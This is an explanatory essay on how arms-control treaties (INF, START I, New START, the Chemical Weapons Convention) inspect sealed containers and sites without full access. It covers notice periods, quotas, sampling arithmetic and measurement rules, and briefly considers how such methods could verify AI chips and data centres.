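# On-site inspection of sealed containers: how treaties verify contents without full access, and what AI hardware would require

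## Why treaties inspect containers they may not open

In an on-site inspection, officials of one state or of an international body visit another state's military or industrial sites to check that it is keeping an arms control agreement. Much of what they check is in closed containers: a missile in its launch tube, a warhead in a crate, nerve agent in an artillery shell. The inspected party, the state that owns the site, will usually let inspectors count the containers and measure them from outside, but will rarely let them look inside at will. Negotiators have been developing methods for this situation since the 1980s, and some researchers now ask whether similar methods could check AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models.

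The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, raised the problem clearly. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, including the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *INF Treaty*, Moscow had been deploying the SS-20 since 1977 and could aim it at any part of Western Europe. The treaty did not ban the SS-25, a newer Soviet missile with one warhead, because its range of 10,500 km was above the limit.

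The treaty also let either side convert an emptied missile base for missiles outside the ban, and the Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. American inspectors could therefore return to a former SS-20 base and find mobile launchers there again, each with a sealed canister used to store, carry and fire the missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* reports that American negotiators objected that a canister labelled SS-25 might hold an SS-20, and that only the number of warheads distinguished the two systems. The two governments agreed to use neutron counters, which could tell one warhead from three through the canister wall.

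### Presence and absence

Inspectors arrive with a declaration, the other party's formal statement of what it holds and where. They may have to determine whether a closed container holds what its owner declared, or whether it is free of undeclared items of inspection (objects that the treaty limits or bans and that inspectors have a right to look for).

Confirming that an object is present is usually easier than confirming that it is absent. The declared object has some feature that inspectors can detect, and an honest owner wants them to detect it. The owner can move the object closer to the detector, hold it still for an hour, or bring out a known example for comparison.

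When inspectors need to confirm that a banned object is absent, an honest owner has nothing to show them. A detector may register nothing because the crate is empty or because shielding inside it blocks the signal. A cheating owner chooses where and how to hide the object, and probably knows how the detector works. If the treaty bans several kinds of object, the inspectors have to rule out each of them. A clean result covers only one container on one day, and is no evidence about the other containers at the site, let alone an undeclared warehouse.

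Treaties address that wider problem through when and where inspectors visit. A short-notice inspection gives the inspected party little time to move or disguise anything. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection that one party requests because it suspects a violation, and the site need not have been declared. Portal monitoring stations inspectors permanently at a factory's exits, where they check anything leaving that is large enough to hold a banned item. None of these methods proves that a country has no banned missiles. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach those who want limits on AI, concludes that nobody will prove this, and that the practical aim is to detect serious cheating early enough to respond.

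The INF negotiators let inspectors rule out a forbidden SS-20 by confirming that a canister held a permitted SS-25. Each canister holds one missile, so if the neutron pattern is that of a single warhead, the missile is an SS-25 and the canister contains no SS-20. This method works only where the permitted and forbidden contents cannot be present together and differ in a way that can be detected from outside. A storage crate that may lawfully hold spare parts, tools or nothing has no such distinguishing sign. As a further check, inspectors could pick one canister at random and have the owner open it.

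Confirming that a weapon is present is sometimes harder than confirming that it is absent. A state that has promised to dismantle warheads has a motive to hand over a convincing dummy and keep the real weapon. The features that distinguish a real warhead from a dummy are the ones the state most wants to hide.

### What the owner stands to lose

Opening the lid would answer both questions, but owners refuse to allow it for several reasons. A well-designed procedure can address some of these reasons better than others.

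For nuclear weapons, the main reason to keep containers closed is to protect design secrets. The shape, mass and composition of a warhead's nuclear material would help a rival copy the warhead or work out how to defeat it, and would help a third country build its first. Safety is another reason. An SS-25 canister held a solid-fuel missile with a live nuclear warhead on top. Every extra handling step adds some risk of an accident and takes the weapon off duty for a while. Drilling into a chemical shell can release the agent.

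Protecting commercial secrets matters wherever the banned activity looks like ordinary industry. Daley cites an example from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe of a fermenter that could produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a plant that may be full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection regime, which Daley attributes partly to the technology and partly to politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

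What an inspector learns could also help someone plan an attack. Daley draws on Vaynman and Andrew Coe, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side also exposes the other's weaknesses, which an adversary could exploit in a later crisis or war. A road-mobile missile's main protection is that an enemy does not know where it is. An inspector who has seen which shelters a base uses, how many launchers are in them and how quickly they can leave has learned most of what a targeting staff would want, even if the missile canisters stay closed.

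Arms control lawyers have a partial answer in managed access, which lets the inspected party shield its secrets during a visit as long as it still answers the inspectors' question. Daley proposes a stricter standard for AI, which he calls "filterability". The monitoring channel would separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. His test case is a hypothetical US-Chinese agreement to declare every training run above a set amount of computation. Data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of power and need cooling and networking. But one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who examines what it is running could also learn how fast the state can mobilise computing power and how a leading laboratory organises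 its most valuable work. Daley admits that it is still conjecture whether filterability would hold up against a hostile state.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Inspectors can miss a violation by passing a container that holds something forbidden, or raise a false alarm by flagging one that doesn't. With a given instrument, making one error less likely makes the other more likely, because a stricter threshold catches more cheats but also flags more honest owners whose containers happen to give unusual readings.

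When violations are rare, even a test that is good by most standards can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a country has 1,000 canisters, one of which hides a banned missile, and the test flags 90 per cent of canisters that hide a banned missile and 1 per cent of the others. If inspectors test all 1,000, they should expect about ten false alarms and 0.9 of a true one, so about eleven in twelve alarms would be false.

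An alarm therefore has to trigger a further step that settles the matter. Under the INF Treaty, that step was for the owner to open the canister. The more false alarms a test produces, the more canisters that comply with the treaty have to be opened, and the less secrecy the inspection preserves.

How many missed violations a state can accept depends on how much harm each would do. A single hidden SS-20 would hardly have changed the military balance in Europe. A hundred would have, but they would have been much harder to hide because they need crews, launchers, spares and exercises. Instruments have measurable detection limits, which narrows the disagreement, but somebody still has to decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable. Daley, following Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, treats that decision as political and describes a cycle that can follow. Fear of espionage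 leads the inspected party to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which revive the fear of espionage.

### From three inspections or seven to New START

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some tremors each year would require a site visit to identify their cause. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley points out, neither figure came from a technical expert. Each was a judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, weighed against how much spying it would tolerate.

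American opponents of the ban correctly pointed out that an explosion in a large enough underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal. Estimates of how much this would help a cheat depended on assumptions about the geology, the digging and the other traces such a project would leave. Opponents chose assumptions that favoured the cheat, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way and the consequences of getting caught. The negotiators failed to agree on a comprehensive ban, divided over procedures and treaty language as well as the number of inspections. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed inspectors on the ground.

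For the next two decades the superpowers relied mainly on satellites and other remote monitoring. The Soviet position on inspections changed under Gorbachev. In the Stockholm Document of September 1986, an agreement on military exercises in Europe, the Soviet Union and 34 other states accepted inspections on their own territory that they could not refuse. The INF Treaty was signed fifteen months later.

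| Agreement | Signed | Subject | Years of on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988 to 2001 |
| START I | 1991 | Long-range nuclear missiles and bombers | 1995 to 2009 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Chemical weapons and the industry that could make them | Since 1997 |
| New START | 2010 | Deployed long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | 2011 to 2020 |

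These agreements put different weight on the two questions. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missile, so once both sides had destroyed their stocks in 1991, any SS-20 was a violation and inspectors had to check that none remained. START I and New START capped weapons that both sides kept, so inspectors also had to confirm numbers and types. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors work for an international organisation in The Hague, extended inspection to private chemical plants and gave its members the right to request challenge inspections.

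Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, 18 years before the treaty itself did. After that, each side could monitor the other only with satellites and other intelligence. When the United States formally accused Russia in July 2014 of breaching the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, it had no right under the treaty to send inspectors. Inspections might not have settled the dispute, because they had covered only declared sites and a state can build a new missile elsewhere. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019 when the United States withdrew.

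### US-Russian talks up to December 2026

That left New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, although the two governments extended the treaty in 2021 for five years. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, he said that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly wanted its defeat in Ukraine. Whether or not that was his main motive, he was expressing the worry that inspections could help an enemy with targeting. Moscow still promised to keep to the numerical limits, and in September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty ended if Washington did the same. The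 United States did not take up the offer, and New START expired on 5 February 2026.

Talks about a successor have produced only statements of intent. The day after the treaty expired, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Russian and American negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi had agreed on the need to start arms control talks as soon as possible. On 23 February, officials from both countries met in Geneva to discuss a possible multilateral treaty, according to *Reuters* (2026), a wire report relayed by the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg. By late September, Peskov was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). One obstacle is disagreement over who should take part. The United States wants China in any new treaty, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller than the other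 two, and Russia responds to the American demand by asking for Britain and France to be included.

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The last of the four points in their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. They gave no time frame and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue, whether with Washington alone or with Beijing as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). On 2 December, Peskov said in Vedomosti's *Песков* (2026) that relations with the United States were not moving at all, though he was not speaking of arms control in particular.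 Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, said in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China in any format.

The steps that outside analysts think feasible would not bring inspectors back soon. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China could notify each other before missile launches, and that China could set up a crisis centre like those in Washington and Moscow. A far more ambitious step would be for all three to keep voluntarily to New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, without a formal verification system.

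In September DeCamp reported no sign that either Russia or the United States had deployed extra warheads or launchers since the expiry. That is some evidence about launchers, because satellites can photograph silos, submarines in port and bombers on a runway. It is weaker evidence about warheads, because extra ones would go under the nose cones of missiles already in service, where satellites cannot count them.

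## Short notice and the choice of which containers to check

Inspectors counting items that satellites cannot detect have to reach a site before its owner has time to rearrange it. Once there, they can seldom examine everything. Treaties therefore set deadlines for getting a team to the site and rules about what the team may choose to inspect.

### An INF inspection hour by hour

The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out 60 short-notice inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between June 1988 and June 1991, the most the treaty allowed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty's inspection protocol set a time limit for almost every step.

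Well before any visit, each side sent the other a list of up to 200 proposed inspectors. The receiving side had 20 days to say which of them it accepted. It then had to issue them visas valid for at least two years, so that neither government could later delay an inspection by processing visas slowly.

An inspection began with a message through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange official notices. The message had to arrive at least 16 hours before the team was due to land. It gave the airport, the landing time, the inspectors' names and when they would announce which site they wanted to see, but not the site itself.

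Escorts from the inspected party met the plane and examined the team's equipment to make sure it had no functions unrelated to the treaty. The team named the site between 4 and 24 hours after landing. Within one hour of the site being named, the inspected party had to stop missiles, missile stages, launchers and support equipment covered by the treaty from leaving it, and within nine hours of the naming it had to bring the team there.

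On arrival, the escorts told the team leader how many treaty items the site held and provided a diagram of their locations. The inspected party therefore had to commit to a number before it knew where the inspectors would look. Briefings were limited to one hour so the hosts could not use them to stall. The team of up to ten people then had 24 hours to inspect the site. It could split into groups of two or more and check any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold a treaty item. The escorts could agree to eight extra hours, but no team took an extension in the first three years, according to FAS's *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment*.

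If an object or building did not match its description, the inspectors asked the escorts to explain. If they were not satisfied, they could ask for a photograph, which an escort took with the inspectors' Polaroid camera. The escort made two prints, one for each side. The question and the photograph went into the inspection report, which the two sides had four hours to finish on site and both team chiefs signed. Officials in the capitals, rather than the inspectors, then decided whether to take the matter to the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes, in Geneva.

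### What could still leave the site

The inspected party could tell roughly where the team was going from the message sent 16 hours ahead, because inspectors had to land at the entry point nearest their target. FAS's *INF Short-Notice Inspections* counts 72 bases and support facilities in the western Soviet Union that American teams reached through Moscow. Preparing all 72 for a visit would have been a huge task.

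But a party that was cheating at one site did not need to prepare the other 71. It knew where its illegal missile was, and after the message arrived it had at least 20 hours to drive the missile away before the site was named. Keeping the target secret therefore gave only limited protection against a well-organised cheat. It mainly forced the cheat to react to every message, up to 20 times a year, and each hurried departure added to the risk that a satellite would photograph something odd or a soldier would talk.

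The freeze began an hour after the team named the site, so a launcher that was ready to move could still leave. For the next eight hours, the inspected party enforced the freeze itself because the inspectors were still travelling. The freeze covered only treaty items, so ordinary lorries could keep leaving. A cheating party could hide a missile stage in one of them, but it would have to drive a very large load out of a site that the other side's analysts now had reason to watch.

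A much shorter deadline would have been hard to meet. Both countries set aside military aircraft for the inspectors, and the US Air Force had backup planes in case of a breakdown, according to FAS. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* described an American operation of 200 people in 19 time zones. In April 1989 two Soviet teams landed in Washington on the same day and only then named the sites they would inspect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). One team chose a missile storage site in Alabama, and the other chose an old launch test complex near Cape Canaveral.

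### Quotas

The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. A quota limits how much spying and disruption the inspected party must accept. It also lets the inspecting party arrive without giving a reason, because the quota already allows the visit.

The same quota could cover a much larger share of the American sites than of the Soviet ones. Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history of the American agency that ran the inspections, counts 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones. If neither side inspected the same site twice in a year, 20 inspections would cover 65 per cent of the American sites and 15 per cent of the Soviet ones.

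New START allowed 18 inspections a year. The US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010) lists ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required a team to name its site within four hours of landing, whereas a team under the INF Treaty had to wait at least four hours. If a New START team went on to another site, its hosts could take up to 24 hours to deliver it there, compared with nine under the INF Treaty. The longer delay made little difference for a missile silo, which cannot be moved, but more for a mobile launcher. Where a facility consisted of separate inspection sites joined by roads, the annex also exempted containers and vehicles on those roads from the freeze on movement, and from inspection, until they reached one of the sites.

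A country that is cheating can use inspection quotas to work out when a site is safe from inspection. According to FAS, START I set a single quota of 15 inspections a year for both routine checks of declared numbers and visits to suspect sites, with at most two at any one facility. After the second, the facility's operators knew they would have no more inspections of this kind until the following year.

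### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*), a member must admit a challenge inspection anywhere on its territory, whether or not it has declared the site. The accusing member sends its request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the inspectors. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, then has 12 hours to block the request by a three-quarters majority of all its members if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

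The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states a broad right to request challenge inspections, but the timetable is slow. The limits below come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's page *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* and apply to sites that the inspected state has not declared.

| Step | INF short-notice inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
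| Inspected party learns the site | 4 to 24 hours after the team lands | At least 12 hours before the team lands |
| Control of movement begins | Within 1 hour of naming the site | Within 12 hours of landing |
| Team reaches the site | Within 9 hours of naming the site | Within 36 hours of landing |
| Team gets access | After briefings of up to 1 hour | Within 108 hours of landing |
| Length of inspection | 24 hours, plus 8 by agreement | 84 hours, or longer by agreement |

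With the minimum notice, five days can pass between the naming of the site and inspectors going inside. Much of that time is for negotiating the site's boundary. The inspected state can propose a wider boundary than the one the accuser drew, and the two sides then have up to 72 hours at the site to negotiate. Because the procedure could apply to any private factory or military laboratory in the world, the treaty's negotiators gave the owner time to prepare for managed access. The process is faster at most declared facilities, where the team reaches the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and goes inside after a briefing of no more than three hours.

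During the first 24 of the 120 hours, nobody has to record what leaves an undeclared site. For up to a day after that, the inspected state may keep the record itself, using traffic logs, photographs or video. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they watch the exits and can check outgoing vehicles, but they may not search people or their private cars.

A state could use those five days to remove papers, samples and small stocks of chemicals, so the procedure is better suited to finding a factory than small stocks. Removing a production line would be much harder, and so would cleaning the ground well enough that the air, soil and waste-water samples inspectors are allowed to take at the perimeter reveal nothing.

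### Why nobody has used the right

As far as is publicly known, no member has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. This has several possible explanations, with different implications for anyone designing a new treaty.

The threat of inspection may have deterred violations, but this is difficult to test because a government that decides against building a secret plant does not announce it. Deterrence cannot be the whole explanation, since members have accused one another of violations and still not requested an inspection. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France concluded that Syria, a member, had used chemical weapons in the town of Douma, and responded with airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions their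 choice of one of the targets. However, the OPCW was already sending a fact-finding team to Douma, so a challenge inspection was not the only way to get experts into the country.

The political consequences explain more of states' reluctance to request inspections. The accuser has to state which part of the Convention it thinks the other state has broken and provide the information behind its suspicion, some of which may come from spies or intercepted messages. The accused may retaliate with a request of its own. The Convention also offers less confrontational steps, including a formal request for clarification that the other state must answer within ten days.

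Governments may also fear that the inspectors will find nothing. The Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if it did, considers whether the accuser should pay some of the cost. The damage to the accuser's reputation would probably be worse than the expense. Five days is long enough to remove a good deal of evidence, so an accuser could be right about the violation and still get a report that appears to clear the other side.

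The record of the INF Treaty suggests that states use inspections much more readily when they don't have to accuse anyone. In the first three years, both sides used every short-notice inspection they were allowed, and none of those visits required a stated suspicion. According to Harahan, states also carried out five inspections in 1987, called challenge inspections, under the 1986 Stockholm Document on military exercises. These concerned large exercises that the host had announced in advance, so a visit was much less of an insult. Some officials and analysts worry that the Convention's unused right will eventually stop deterring anyone. A yearly quota of visits that need no justification would avoid that problem, but it would also open many innocent sites to foreign inspectors.

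### Imposed inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and demanded that Iraq give inspectors immediate, unrestricted access to any place, record or vehicle they wanted to see. The inspections did not rest on the kind of bargain described above, and Iraq had no quota and no right to shield secrets.

Iraq obstructed the inspectors anyway. In June 1991, near Falluja, a team tried to intercept trucks carrying away uranium enrichment equipment, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep it back. The inspectors had the right to stop the trucks but no means of enforcing it on the spot. However, they had photographs and the support of the Security Council, and Iraq later surrendered the equipment.

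These inspections uncovered far more than earlier monitoring had. Before the war, analysts thought Iraq was at least four or five years from having enough nuclear material for a bomb. David Kay, who had led inspections there for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the US Senate that it had been 12 to 18 months away. Even so, Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995, after four years of inspections. Inspectors got such wide access because Iraq had lost a war and faced the threat of another, and a government negotiating freely would not accept it.

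The IAEA drew on the experience when it wrote the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their ordinary nuclear inspection arrangements. It gives inspectors "complementary access", which the IAEA's *Strengthening measures* page says is for checking that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities and for resolving questions about what it has declared. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) puts the usual notice at least 24 hours ahead. The notice falls to two hours when inspectors already at a nuclear site for another purpose ask to see a different part of it. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* notes that the agency may give even less notice in exceptional circumstances.

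Two hours' notice is feasible because the inspectors are already on site. That is enough time to lock a cabinet or wheel out a small machine, but probably not to dismantle a laboratory. Where inspectors are not already on site, a day's notice gives the owner more time to hide or remove equipment. Inspectors can partly make up for this by wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material, which are hard to remove completely even after the equipment has gone.

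### How many containers to check

Suppose inspectors arrive in time and find 200 closed canisters. They could check all of them, but each check takes time and reveals a little more about the contents. If they choose canisters at random, they can calculate how few they need to check.

Call the number of containers N, and suppose that D of them hide a violation. The inspectors check n containers. Any particular illegal container has a chance of n/N of being among those they check, so its chance of escaping is 1 − n/N. The inspectors miss the violation altogether only if all D escape, and the probability of that is about

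(1 − n/N)^D

The exact figure is slightly lower, because each illegal container that escapes takes up one of the unchecked places and leaves fewer for the rest. If the inspectors are willing to accept a probability β of missing everything, they set the expression equal to β and solve for n:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

With 200 canisters, ten violations and a 10 per cent chance of a miss, β^(1/D) is 0.794, so the inspectors have to check about 20.6 per cent of the canisters, or 41. The table adds two cases with AI chips, assuming that inspectors can tell individual chips apart.

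| Items (N) | Violations (D) | Accepted chance of missing all of them (β) | Items to check (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 canisters | 10 | 10% | 41 |
| 100,000 chips | 1,000 | 5% | 300 |
| 100,000 chips | 10 | 5% | 25,900 |

The two chip cases differ only in the number of violations. If 1 per cent of the 100,000 chips are in violation, a sample of 300 will very probably include one, and the same sample would work almost as well for a million chips at the same rate. If only ten chips are in violation, inspectors have to check more than a quarter of the total for the same chance of finding one. If only one is, they have to check 95,000.

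Under the INF limits, ten inspectors working in five pairs for 24 hours without a break could spend nearly three hours on each of 41 canisters, or 24 minutes on each of 300 chips. With 25,900 chips, each pair would have 17 seconds per chip.

The inspectors therefore need to decide how small a violation they care about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, since rules at that scale would cover the most advanced AI systems without intruding on smaller work. By that standard, ten unaccounted-for chips hardly matter, and inspectors could reasonably aim to detect 1,000. Inspectors looking for nuclear warheads would need a much lower threshold, because a single warhead can destroy a city.

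The same calculation applies to the choice of sites. Suppose that five of the 130 Soviet INF sites had each hidden a banned missile, and that inspectors chose 20 of the 130 sites at random each year and always found any missile at the sites they visited. They would have had a 57 per cent chance of finding at least one missile in the first year, and a 92 per cent chance over three years if the missiles stayed where they were.

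### When the calculation fails

That proviso is demanding. If the owner of the 200 canisters has time to swap eight of the ten illegal ones for lawful ones before the team arrives, the inspectors' chance of finding a violation by checking 41 falls from 90 per cent to 37 per cent. If the owner swaps all ten, it falls to zero, however many canisters they check. An owner who can move canisters between buildings during the inspection may also be able to put the illegal ones in a building that the inspectors have already finished. To prevent this, the inspectors need to stop movement within the site as well as through the gate, or put seals on what they have checked.

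The calculation also assumes that the list of containers is complete. A sample from a declared data centre will not include chips in an undeclared building. Baker and colleagues therefore treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for the use of known ones.

The choice has to be random, too. If the owner can keep inspectors out of a building that holds 50 of the 200 canisters, it can put all ten illegal ones there, and a check of every other canister will find nothing. The same can happen if the owner notices a habit, such as inspectors starting with the row nearest the door. The safest method is to number the containers once they have stopped moving, then draw numbers by lot in front of both sides. This also reassures the owner, who might otherwise suspect inspectors of choosing the containers that most interest their intelligence service. Under the Chemical Weapons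 Convention, the inspected state can ask inspectors to pick a set number or percentage of buildings, and the same method can apply to the contents of a sensitive building. Inspectors with a good tip will do better to follow it than to draw lots, but they can't then use the formula to infer anything about the containers they didn't check.

Finally, the test can miss a violation. If it detects an illegal canister only half the time, inspectors have to check 82 canisters instead of 41. If only one canister is illegal and the test detects 80 per cent of violations, checking all 200 still leaves a 20 per cent chance of missing it. Larger samples also produce more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, 41 checks will produce fewer than one on average, while 25,900 checks will produce about 259.

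These figures assume that each check succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is unlikely if one owner has hidden all ten items in the same way. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the owner has found shielding that hides all ten from the detector. With 41 canisters checked, the overall chance of missing all ten is then 28 per cent instead of 10, and inspectors could not get it below 20 per cent even by checking every canister. They would do better to add a different kind of measurement that the same shielding does not block.

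## Measuring, viewing and X-raying a container

Inspectors usually start with a tape measure. A crate shorter than the smallest item a treaty limits cannot hold any limited item, regardless of shielding. START I's negotiators based their rules for closed containers on this fact. Each American team carried five 30-metre tapes and ten 3-metre ones, according to the US State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*.

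### Measure, open, unload

Annex 1 of START I's inspection protocol, which appears in the US State Department's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects*, set out up to three steps for inspecting an ordinary container.

1. The inspectors measured the container. If it was too small to hold an item of inspection, they had finished with it.
2. If it was large enough, the escort could open it. The inspectors looked inside and, where necessary, measured the contents. If they could then tell that the contents were what the owner had declared, they had finished.
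3. If they still could not tell, the escort took the contents out and the inspectors examined them in the open.

The escort chose which step to offer, and could skip the measuring if a container was obviously large enough. But the escort had to demonstrate the contents "to the satisfaction of inspectors". According to the American government's commentary on the treaty, on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, the burden of proof was on the inspected party. The inspected party could therefore begin with the step that revealed least, but had to go further if the inspectors were still unsure.

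The inspectors had to stop examining a container as soon as one step answered the question. If they looked into a crate and found radar parts, they could not go on to study the radar.

The annex applied the same approach to other closed or covered things.

| Object | What the escort could offer |
|---|---|
| Object under a cover | Measure it, or remove some or all of the cover |
| Vehicle or building | Measure the space inside or the doors, or view the interior |
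| Launch canister declared empty | Remove at least one end cap and look in, or take out the contents |
| Launch canister declared full | View and measure the outside only |

If a building's doors were too narrow for a missile, the building needed no further check, however large its interior was. When inspectors looked inside a building, the escort chose where they stood, but it had to be somewhere they could see the whole interior.

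Under START I, an escort had to prove that a canister declared empty was empty, but never had to open one declared full. The treaty capped missiles without banning them, and each declared missile counted towards its owner's limit. An owner therefore gained nothing by passing off an empty canister as full, but could exceed the limit by hiding an extra missile in a canister declared empty. Under the INF Treaty's outright ban, a full canister was the suspicious one. START I's rule did leave a risk that an owner would declare one type of missile and load another, which measuring the outside would reveal only if the two types used canisters of different sizes.

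Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could also clear a container by weighing it. The two governments agreed the details in December 1989, in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* (Federation of American Scientists). If a container was large enough to hold a banned missile but the owner declared that it did not, the owner could have inspectors weigh it on portable scales instead of opening it. Inspectors cleared the container if it weighed less than 97 per cent of the missile's weight, and otherwise the owner had to open it. An owner might have tried to cheat by removing parts from the missile to reduce its weight, though missile stages had their own weight limits.

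Under the memorandum, if inspectors forgot their scales or measuring tapes, or the equipment broke through no fault of the hosts, the hosts did not have to prove the container's contents in any other way.

### The smallest thing worth finding

Before inspectors can clear a container by measuring it, the two sides have to agree how small an object they are looking for. The US State Department's *Size Criteria to Be Used During Inspections and Continuous Monitoring* lists the figures for START I. During routine inspections of missile sites in the former Soviet Union, American inspectors used dimensions of 7.4 metres long by 1.80 metres across for the SS-25, and 6.9 by 1.86 metres for a newer missile, the RS-12M Variant 2. But for missiles leaving a factory, the dimensions for the RS-12M Variant 2 were 17.46 by 1.76 metres.

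The difference probably arises because a missile can be in one piece or several. START I distinguished between missiles stored and moved in separate stages and missiles kept assembled in a launch canister, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles, and Structures*. If a factory ships only assembled missiles, inspectors at its gate can look for something as long as a whole missile. At a depot, they might find a first stage on its own, which a 17-metre threshold would miss. The American figures fit this explanation. The Peacekeeper was over 21 metres long, but its makers shipped it in stages, and its factory threshold was only 8.4 by 2.3 metres.

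The same contrast appeared under the INF Treaty, which let each side station inspectors at one of the other's factories. The Votkinsk plant, about 1,000 km east of Moscow, assembled whole missiles, so American inspectors there examined railcars at least 14 metres long. The plant at Magna, Utah, had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, a banned two-stage American missile. According to FAS, Soviet inspectors there at first looked for anything at least 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. The 1989 memorandum cut the length to 3.25 metres.

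A lower length threshold makes it harder to smuggle out a missile in pieces, but it also subjects more innocent traffic to inspection. An ordinary lorry can carry a 3.25-metre load, but few vehicles can carry a 14-metre one. At Magna, inspectors could look inside every vehicle above the threshold and measure its cargo. The main exception was vehicles carrying explosives such as nitroglycerin. Inspectors could measure each type of these vehicles once, and then had to let that type pass without stopping.

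Measurements also need a tolerance. The INF memorandum treated a container as large enough to hold a missile if each of its dimensions was at least 99 per cent of the missile's. An owner therefore could not avoid inspection with a crate that measured a centimetre short.

### Counting warheads under covers

START I inspectors also had to check how many warheads a missile carried, without learning what the warheads looked like. A long-range missile's warheads travel inside re-entry vehicles, cones that protect them as they fall back through the atmosphere. These cones sit on a platform in the missile's front section, often under a protective shroud.

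Annex 3, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects*, let the owner prepare the front section where inspectors could not see it. For a missile in a silo, the procedure could run as follows:

- The inspectors used a satellite receiver to check that they were at the silo they had chosen. They then watched its upper edge from no more than 50 metres away while the crew opened it.
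- If the crew removed the front section, two inspectors could look into the silo for up to one minute to confirm that the crew had taken all of it.
- The inspectors followed the vehicle carrying the front section and kept it in sight all the way to the viewing site.
- Before the crew took off the shroud, the inspectors searched the site for other re-entry vehicles. They then either watched all the exits or sealed them while the crew worked inside.
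- The crew could put covers over the re-entry vehicles and the platform. The inspectors could look at the covers beforehand and measure any hard ones.
- The inspectors viewed the result for at most 15 minutes, from a place that the escort chose no more than five metres away.
- Afterwards they could search the site again, including the space under the shroud.

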